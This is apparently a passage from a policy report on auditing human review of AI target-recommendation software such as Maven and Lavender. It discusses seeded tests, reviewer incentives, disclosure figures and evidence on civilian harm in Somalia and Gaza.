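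This method can separate deference from ignorance if auditors know the right answers. Suppose a test contains 100 false nominations. If reviewers recognise 70 of them before seeing the machine's label but reject only 30 afterwards, they have abandoned 40 correct judgements. If they recognise only 30 at first and reject the same 30 afterwards, the label has not changed their judgements, and they need better evidence or more skill. Without the right answers, auditors would know how often reviewers changed their minds but not whether those changes were mistakes. The method also takes extra time, so the EDPS suggests it for tasks that are not urgent.

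### How airports use seeded tests

In a seeded test, auditors know the right answers because they have planted the errors. Airports have long tested their security staff this way. Real bombs and guns are extremely rare in passengers' bags, so software adds fictional ones to the X-ray images of 1 to 4 per cent of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item, and the software immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, they examine the bag again without it.

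In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. A score based on a few tests partly reflects luck, because some weapons are harder to see than others. Reliability is rated from 0, where differences between people's scores are pure chance, to 1, where they are entirely real. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the tests were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of the items.

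A reliability of 0.7 is good enough for a rough comparison, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the score could affect someone's job. Lengthening the test raises reliability according to a standard formula, *r*₂ = *kr*₁/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁), where *r*₁ is the present reliability, *r*₂ is the new reliability, and *k* is how many times longer the test becomes. Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 would take a test almost four times as long, or about 390 fictional items per screener.

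A good score might also mean only that someone is good at spotting fake images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that the images sometimes look unrealistic. According to Buser and colleagues, screeners in that study found about a third of them unrealistic. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The scores did predict how well screeners detected the real items. An earlier study had found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another, so the result may depend on image quality.

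The usual airport score is also incomplete because it counts only the fictional weapons that a screener catches, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would score 100 per cent. To measure sensitivity, testers also need harmless cases. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes such a test, in which 124 professional screeners examined 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item.

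Seeded tests may also improve people's performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in only 10 per cent of displays. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays and told them after each one whether it had contained a T. For about half of the students, every added display contained a T, and for the others, half of them did. Both versions helped about equally, and false alarms did not increase. But when people had to look for two letters, the added displays mainly helped them find the letter that appeared most often in those displays. Staff who practise only on mislabelled buildings might therefore get no better at noticing that a phone has a new owner.

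### Seeded tests for targeting

An airport can run these tests during real work because missing a fictional gun harms nobody. If a reviewer approves a fictional target with real coordinates, someone might bomb that location. Promising to remove the target before the strike is not enough, because errors can survive for years in unlinked databases. Seeded tests of target review should therefore be run only in exercises, on computers with no connection to live operations, and in audits of old files.

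The planted errors should come from thoroughly investigated cases. One could be the Syrian cotton gin that an American task force mistook for an explosives factory, with the place disguised so that reviewers do not recognise it. Others could involve a phone that a fighter has sold, a man who shares a fighter's name, or a family that has moved into an abandoned command post. Testers should mix these with correct nominations and record how often reviewers reject each kind.

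A useful exercise can be short. Suppose 12 analysts divide 200 files among themselves, half of them false nominations, and spend 20 minutes on each. The work takes about 67 hours in total, or less than six hours per analyst. If the group catches 80 of the 100 false nominations, its true catch rate is probably between 72 and 88 per cent. That is enough to judge the group but not to rank its members, because each would have seen only eight or nine false files.

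People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so an exercise in which half the nominations are false will probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors in practice. An exercise with 100 false nominations among 1,000 would be more realistic but would take each analyst about three and a half working days. The testers should also reproduce the usual queue, deadlines and pressure from superiors.

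Reviewers will usually know that they are in an exercise and may take more care, so their score may be better than their performance in a war. Comparing the time they spend on each file would reveal part of the difference. If analysts take 15 minutes per file in the exercise and 40 seconds during a campaign, their exercise score is no evidence about the campaign. Auditors would then need to have an independent team check a sample of the nominations that reviewers approved in the campaign, using the same methods as for a sample of the machine's list.

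### The power to refuse and the will to do it

A reviewer who passes every seeded test may still approve false nominations when a commander is waiting. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person's oversight is effective only if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Exhaustion can take away self-control, and a reviewer who wants to please a superior may lack the right intentions. Seeded tests mainly measure knowledge, so auditors need other evidence for the other three conditions.

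Auditors could check whether reviewers have the power to refuse by finding out what happened after each rejection. Superiors may have reversed it, sent the file to someone more compliant or moved the reviewer to another job. The EDPS describes how Polish job centres used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into groups that received different levels of help. The rules allowed advisers to change the software's decision, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. An auditor who read only the rules would have concluded that the advisers had a real choice.

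To assess reviewers' intentions, auditors could look at what the organisation rewards. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), software matched tax and welfare records to find people who supposedly owed the government money. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because their performance targets favoured volume. According to the EDPS, they had the understanding and the theoretical power to override the software. Lavender's reviewers reportedly faced similar demands for volume.

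Paperwork can also discourage rejections. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after every override may accept the machine's recommendation to avoid justifying themselves. Requiring a short reason for both approvals and rejections would remove that difference, though reviewers with long queues might paste the same sentence each time.

Laws rarely go into this much detail. Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government software and found that seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, but none gave a standard for what counts as meaningful. He thinks such policies can do harm by creating a false sense of security and making those who build and adopt the software less accountable. This is a good argument against accepting a human signature as proof of safety, but a weaker one against a policy that requires evidence of how many errors the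 reviewers catch.

### What happens when reviewers are judged by the measure

A measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to improve the number, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. The body count in Vietnam is an extreme example. Reviewers can easily improve their numbers on each measure of review without examining recommendations more carefully.

| If superiors reward | A reviewer can |
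|---|---|
| Longer reviews | Leave the file open while doing something else |
| A certain override rate | Reject that share at random, or reject targets nobody cares about |
| Opening more evidence | Click through the images without studying them |
| Agreement with a colleague | Ask what the colleague decided, or approve everything |
| Sticking to a first judgement | Write down what the machine will probably say |
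| Catching planted errors | Learn what the planted files look like, or reject more of everything |

An order to reject at least 10 per cent of nominations, for instance, could make Reviewer C behave like Reviewer A. Airports already face this risk. Buser and colleagues report that some reward or penalise screeners for their test scores, and a screener can raise the score by pressing the button more often, which also leads to more bag searches.

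Auditors can slow the decay of these measures by combining them, because it is harder to fake several at once. A reviewer who rejects nominations at random will catch few planted errors, and one who rejects everything will also reject the correct nominations. Testers can also keep replacing the planted cases, as the European airport did with at least a tenth of its images each year. The EDPS also lists a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to rotate auditors so that they do not become too close to the organisation they check.

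Judging units and commanders instead of individual reviewers would also help. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can shift responsibility for failures onto the person meant to catch them. A reviewer with 35 seconds per nomination will score badly regardless of ability, and the commander who set that pace is better placed to fix the problem.

### What outsiders could ask for

Lawmakers have mostly asked whether a review takes place. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI's output was "subject to human review and at what point". Three sets of figures would be more informative than a yes, and none would reveal a target, an informer or the design of the software:

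- Rejection counts: how many nominations came from software and how many from people, how many of each the reviewers rejected, and how many rejections superiors reversed.
- Staffing per nomination: the hours that qualified reviewers worked, divided by the number of nominations they handled, for each broad type of target.
- Audit results: the shares of false and correct nominations that reviewers rejected in exercises, the number of cases, and who ran the test.

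Outsiders could check these figures against each other. Suppose a military reports that its reviewers perform like Reviewer B in exercises, catching 80 per cent of false nominations and wrongly rejecting 2.2 per cent of correct ones. In a campaign, they handle 40,000 nominations and reject 300. Even if every nomination were correct, reviewers who performed like B would have rejected about 890 by mistake, so they must have worked differently in the campaign, perhaps because they had less time or were more reluctant to reject nominations. A shortage of time would be an unlikely explanation if 60 reviewers had worked eight hours a day for 30 days, because they would have had about 22 minutes per nomination. It would be more plausible if there had been only six reviewers, who would have had about two minutes per nomination.

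Militaries might object that an enemy could use even these totals, for example to work out how many decoys would overwhelm the reviewers. Publishing the totals months later, for a whole campaign, would reduce that risk, and a legislative committee or inspector could see the details in private. The objection is also less convincing from governments that announce how many targets they have struck, as the White House did in the war with Iran.

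No military is known to publish any of the three. The IDF has described its review procedure but has not said how many nominations its analysts reject. Ukraine publishes confirmed drone hits but not how many claims its analysts reject.

Less is known about what militaries record for themselves. Ukraine's Delta can store who reported a target and when, which helps trace errors but does not measure how carefully anyone checked the target. Before the 2021 war, Israel reportedly did not keep the intelligence that its analysts rejected. The Senate committee's version of the defence bill would have required records of target selection. Such records could give American auditors much of what they need if they also covered the nominations that reviewers refused.

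## Does machine recommendation make strikes more or less precise?

Nobody has published a comparison that isolates the effect of targeting software on civilian harm. The software could plausibly make each strike more precise, and its makers and users say it does, but it also lets a military strike more often. In the two best-documented cases, Somalia and Gaza, commanders reportedly loosened their rules for strikes around the time they began to use the software or came to rely on it heavily, so it is hard to separate the software's effect from that of the looser rules.

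### What "precise" can mean

Strike precision is the degree to which a strike confines its harm to the intended military target. It depends on several things, and a military can improve one while another gets worse.

| What has to be right | Example of a failure | How software might help |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The man is a baker, not a fighter | By comparing more evidence about him |
| Location | He is a fighter, but he moved out last week | By tracking a phone or a vehicle |
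| Weapon accuracy | The bomb misses the house | Not much, since this depends on the bomb's guidance |
| Estimate of civilians present | Planners expect two civilians, but there are twelve | By counting phones, or people on video |

Officials who call a strike precise often mean only that the weapon was accurate. RUSI notes that the IDF usually answers criticism of civilian deaths by citing its precision munitions. A 2,000-pound bomb with a guidance kit is precise in that sense, but its lethal radius is hundreds of metres, so a perfect hit on a fighter's house can also kill his neighbours. The strike on the school in Minab failed in another way, because planners aimed an accurate missile at a building they had wrongly identified.

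Total harm depends on the number of strikes as well as their precision. A military that makes 1,000 strikes and hits the wrong target in 2 per cent of them makes 20 mistakes. If software halves the error rate to 1 per cent but the military then makes 5,000 strikes, it makes 50 mistakes. The software's defenders could truthfully cite the lower error rate, and its critics the higher total. To keep the total at 20 with 5,000 strikes, the error rate would have to fall to 0.4 per cent.

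More strikes might still save lives if they shorten a war. In Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'*, a summary of The Washington Post's investigation, Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America argues that the faster Israel finds and destroys an enemy's capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. But that depends on the enemy giving up. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the reporter Katrina Manson warns against assuming that striking many targets is enough, since people who set out to fight short wars often end up in longer ones.

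### The case for greater precision

Software can examine far more material about each target than an analyst has time to read. RUSI reasons that this should reduce unintended deaths if more intelligence leads to better decisions and the software doesn't raise many false alarms or miss important evidence. It could also quickly show a planner how many civilians each weapon would probably kill. The planner might then choose a smaller bomb, wait until the street was empty or cancel the strike.

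The IDF told The Washington Post that its AI tools had made the human-led process more accurate. "If anything, these tools have minimized collateral damage," it said. The statement, as quoted by Ynet, contains no figures. Palantir told journalists that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the passages of its reply quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) contain no evidence for this.

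Part of the IDF's claim is plausible. Ynet describes tools that estimate how many civilians are in an area by combining drone images with signals from smartphones. RUSI sees no reason to doubt the accuracy of the IDF's estimates, though counting phones could miss small children, who don't carry them. But an accurate estimate protects people only if it changes a decision, and an estimate of 12 civilians will not prevent a strike in which the commander is allowed to kill up to 15.

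Supporters also argue that better software would have prevented particular mistakes. Semafor makes this case for Minab and compares military AI to driverless cars, which can have fewer fatal accidents overall even though each one attracts attention. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, describes a similar argument about a 2021 American drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Maven played no part in the strike, and a member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project.

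The argument about Minab is stronger than the one about Kabul, because comparing old and new images could have exposed the error in Minab. In Kabul, a program that detects people and vehicles in drone video might have drawn attention to civilians, but it could not have established whether a driver was a militant.

Checking for changes like those at Minab would also be practical. Suppose software compared 13,000 fixed sites with recent images and flagged 5 per cent of them. At 20 minutes per site, about 27 analysts could check the 650 flagged sites in one eight-hour day. But Semafor also reports that the military's AI is mostly meant to find unknown or moving targets, not to recheck fixed sites that people have already identified. The Minab argument therefore supports building such a check, but it doesn't show that current targeting software makes strikes more precise.

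### The case against

The main worry is that software makes nominating targets so easy that militaries will attack targets nobody would have bothered to find by hand. A strike on a junior fighter usually brings less military benefit than one on a commander but endangers the people next door just as much. The evidence against junior fighters is also often thinner, because intelligence services spend less time on them. Precision could therefore fall even if the software judged every individual at least as well as an analyst would.

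Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told The Washington Post that the IDF seemed to accept more civilian casualties than before. He said that this, combined with faster targeting and doubts about accuracy, leads to "a higher death count than was previously imagined in war". RUSI concludes that the IDF used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than to refine it, but RUSI had no access to the systems and inferred this mainly from press reports and the number of strikes.

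A military could avoid this problem by using the time it saves to check each target more carefully, since the software doesn't require it to lower a threshold or order more strikes. But commanders who have wanted more targets have usually used faster tools to get them, as the IDF did after its target bank ran low in October 2023.

### How well does Maven detect things?

Most public data on Maven's accuracy describes old versions. When the Pentagon first used it in Somalia in December 2017, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept's account of Manson's book, reports that the first models were right less than 30 per cent of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent.

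Accuracy depended heavily on whether the models had been trained on similar scenes. Manson explains in her interview with Bateman that in early 2022 they were not prepared for Ukraine's snow or for tanks. Engineers gathered more satellite images and retrained the models overnight, using pictures of the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The US headquarters that ran the effort was soon passing "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces, as many as 267 in one day.

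The accuracy figures Bloomberg published in 2024, about 60 per cent for Maven and 84 per cent for human analysts, are therefore out of date, and nobody appears to have published newer ones. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) says accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain, but does not date the measurement. Manson also reports that automatic target recognition has not worked well on American drones. In 2025, officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that adapted Maven models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but engineers then struggled to install them on different drones.

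Maven's present models are probably better than those of 2024, since engineers have had two more years to improve them. But even if their detection accuracy were known, it would not be enough to establish how precise the strikes are. An operator can reject a false detection before it leads to a strike. A strike based on a correct detection can still be wrongful, because the software may correctly mark a van without identifying who is inside.

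### The van in Barisha

A strike in north-western Syria may have been a case of this kind. On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided a compound near the village of Barisha, where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, was hiding. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven then detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The article, written for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, takes its account of Maven's role from Manson's book.

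The vehicle was a van carrying three men. Helicopter fire killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand and suffered serious injuries to his left. He said they worked at an olive press and his friends were driving him home.

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the decision from a military report that the broadcaster sued to obtain. At 11.26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had just fought other people. It turned towards the compound, about 344 metres from soldiers on the ground, and drove another 165 metres before anyone tried to stop it. At 11.27 an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of it. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver had only two or three seconds to react before the van came under attack.

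The Pentagon maintained that the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warnings, but its evidence was weak. A pilot had reported secondary explosions, which can indicate weapons on board, but investigators could not establish what had exploded. Officials first suggested that someone in the van had fired on the helicopters, then acknowledged in a 2020 email that nobody had. The analyst who summarised the case recommended a classified annex setting out any intelligence that the men were fighters, but Central Command later found no record of such an annex. Investigators questioned Barakat's truthfulness but apparently never spoke to him.

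Barakat's account fits receipts showing that he had taken olives to a press in the days before the strike. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that the Pentagon had opened a new investigation. The Pentagon has never released the results, according to Shabibi.

If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the strike was a mistake because people wrongly judged the vehicle to be a threat. They had about a minute to decide, in the dark, during a raid. Without the detection, they might not have noticed the van in time to attack it. But they might also have missed a van full of armed men, and soldiers could have died. Better detection gives people more objects to judge, and whether that makes strikes more precise depends on how well they judge them.

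### Somalia before and after Maven

The most direct attempt to compare civilian harm before and after AI targeting arrived covers Somalia, where the United States has bombed the militant group al-Shabaab for years. *Maven's dawn* (2026), Airwars' version of Shabibi's article, reports that Maven arrived at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before its arrival and the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the main results, and the last two rows of the table are derived from them.

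| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes per month | 2.7 | 6.4 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

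The evidence that individual strikes became less precise is weaker. A few strikes can account for most of a death toll, as Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) shows for Yemen, so one or two bad strikes could explain the 19 deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians, which is less sensitive to a few very deadly strikes, rose from about 14 per cent to at least 20 per cent. But there were so few strikes that chance alone could have produced this difference, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

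The figures are evidence against the claim that Maven quickly made American strikes more precise. A large improvement should have lowered the harm per strike, unless something else raised it. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that the AI reduced harm, which is a more cautious claim than saying it caused harm. He acknowledges that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across many cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

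### The rules changed first

The rules for strikes in Somalia also changed, eight months before Maven arrived. On 30 March 2017, President Trump declared the south of the country an "area of active hostilities", which lifted restrictions that President Obama had imposed in 2013. According to Just Security's *Targeting Yemen and the Repeal of Obama Constraints*, those restrictions had required near certainty that a lawful target was present and that civilians were not, as well as an assessment that capture was not feasible.

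The strikes increased soon after this change. Amnesty International's *USA/Somalia* (2019) counts 34 strikes in the last nine months of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined, and 47 in 2018, Maven's first full year. The monthly average rose only from 3.8 to 3.9 between those two periods. Serle (2017) reported that the 2017 total had already reached a record 29 by 19 November, before Maven arrived. Ten of those strikes followed a truck bombing in Mogadishu on 14 October that killed more than 350 people, and Somali officials linked the strikes to the bombing.

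Maven therefore cannot explain the surge in 2017, and it had little visible effect on the number of strikes in 2018. This fits Manson's account that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes spot people and vehicles, including someone hiding in bushes whom every human observer had missed. The War Horse, an American news site about the military, counts at least 61 strikes in 2019, up from 48 the year before. Maven could have contributed to that rise, but nobody has shown that it did.

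The new rules could also explain a rise in harm per strike. Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, said the change lowered the burden of proof for each target. He told Amnesty International that it allowed attacks on almost any adult man seen near known fighters in villages sympathetic to al-Shabaab. US Africa Command replied that he had not accurately described its standards, according to Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US armed forces. General Thomas Waldhauser, then head of the command, had said in 2017 that he would keep the near-certainty rule on civilian harm. If he did, the declaration may have changed who could approve a strike more than how sure they had to be about civilians.

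The New York Times reported in October 2017 that Trump had also dropped the requirement that people targeted outside active war zones pose a continuing, imminent threat (cited in Human Rights Watch 2017). Shabibi names further causes, including approval at lower levels of command and greater use of private contractors.

The two-year "before" period therefore contains about 16 months under the stricter rules and eight under the looser ones, while the "after" period falls entirely under the looser ones. Comparing the eight months from April to November 2017 with the following two years would be fairer, but still a weak test, because those eight months contain only a few dozen strikes.

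### How good are the counts?

The numbers of strikes and deaths are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. Shabibi's minimum figures for only four of those years add up to 104. The most likely explanation is that he counted all alleged strikes, including some that Airwars does not consider likely to be American.

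Kenya has also bombed Somalia. A Guardian article archived by News Sniffer describes a United Nations analysis of 74 air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017, which caused 57 civilian casualties. The UN blamed Kenyan forces for 42 of them. The comparison could be misleading if witnesses or monitors confused Kenyan and American aircraft more often in one period than in the other.

Data collection also changed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, the middle of the "after" period. More thorough monitoring would make strikes look more harmful even if the actual harm had not increased. Africa Command also says that al-Shabaab coerces civilians into making false claims, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019).

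The command's own figures are no better. By mid-2020 it had admitted killing four civilians in Somalia in 13 years. It had assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya from 2016 to 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses, according to researchers cited by The War Horse. A count made that way will miss many deaths. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* that the command has acknowledged 106 strikes so far this year but stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025.

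### What Gaza's casualty figures can and cannot show

Estimates of the civilian share of deaths in Gaza differ widely. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so if everyone else was a civilian, civilians made up 83 per cent of the dead. The IDF said the published figures were wrong but did not specify which. In May 2024 Netanyahu estimated that 14,000 fighters and 16,000 civilians had died, which would make the civilian share 53 per cent.

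Both estimates have weaknesses. A list of named fighters omits fighters whom intelligence staff could not identify, so 83 per cent may be too high. Netanyahu did not publish a list that outsiders could check, and an army that counts unidentified men as fighters will underestimate the civilian share. The health ministry does not separate fighters from civilians.

Even an exact figure would not isolate the effect of Lavender or the Gospel. It would include people killed by ground troops, by artillery, and by strikes on targets that analysts had found without the software. It would also reflect how many civilians the IDF was willing to kill in each strike. Tal Mimran, the former IDF legal adviser, said that in the 2014 war the army accepted one civilian death for a senior militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, put the limit in the present war at 15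 for a low-ranking militant, and The New York Times reported that it might be closer to 20, according to Ynet. These figures are limits, not averages. The IDF maintains that its assessments comply with international law.

A calculation shows why such rules can hide the effect of the software. Let *e* be the share of strikes on wrongly identified targets, *m* the average number of civilians killed per strike on those targets, and *c* the average number killed per strike on real fighters. Average civilian deaths per strike are *em* + (1 − *e*)*c*. The values in the table are invented.

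| | *e* | *m* | *c* | Civilian deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 4 | 3 | 3.10 |
| Software halves misidentification | 5% | 4 | 3 | 3.05 |
| No misidentification at all | 0% | 4 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Original software, stricter limits and smaller bombs | 10% | 4 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

Over ten strikes in this example, perfect identification would save one civilian, while stricter limits and smaller bombs would save more than 22. The civilian share of deaths can therefore be high even when the software is very accurate, and a fall in that share would not prove that the software had improved. RUSI notes that civilian deaths in Gaza slowed after the first months and attributes this mainly to international pressure.

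Even under this calculation, the software may have contributed to the deaths. If software finds junior fighters at home, more strikes will hit houses full of relatives, which raises *c*. More targets also mean more strikes, so total deaths can rise even if deaths per strike stay the same. But commanders must still decide to attack those homes and to use heavy bombs, and casualty totals do not show what they would have decided without the software.

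### A comparison that could isolate the software

To tell whether machine recommendation makes strikes more precise, a military would first need to record which strikes used it. The US military apparently does not always do so. In February 2024 an American strike on a parked car in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing nearby. US forces hit more than 85 targets that night, and Central Command's chief technology officer said machine learning had helped to identify them. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the strike in 2026, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI, then that the command had "no way of knowing". Better records are possible, since the agency that runs Maven's image recognition already has a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products.

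With such records, investigators could compare units that received the software at different times but had the same rules, weapons and kinds of target. Suppose civilian deaths per strike rise from 0.4 to 0.5 in the six months after one unit receives the software. If they rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over the same period in a similar unit without it, perhaps because fighters had moved into towns, the software may have prevented some deaths despite the increase. Investigators could make this kind of comparison between Somalia and Yemen, since Trump loosened the strike rules for parts of both countries in 2017, but the Pentagon would have to reveal when Maven came into use in each.

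Such a study would need roughly 600 strikes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 14 to 20 per cent in the share of strikes that harm civilians. Shabibi had 217 in total. The war with Iran produced more than 13,000, which would be enough if someone recorded how staff had nominated each target and then investigated who died.

A quicker test would apply seeded tests to the software itself. Staff could run it on several hundred past targets whose true nature later became clear, including mistakes such as Minab, using only the information available before each strike. Some analysts would judge the same files with the software and others without it. The developers must not have trained the software on any of these cases.

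That test would measure identification but not the software's effect on the number of strikes. To estimate that effect, a military could give similar staffs the same simulated campaign, some with the software and some without, and let each decide how many targets to attack. Suppose the staff without it approve 100 targets, five of them false, and the staff with it approve 400, twelve of them false. The software would have lowered the error rate from 5 to 3 per cent while more than doubling the number of mistakes. Judges could then assess how many of the additional 300 targets were worth attacking.
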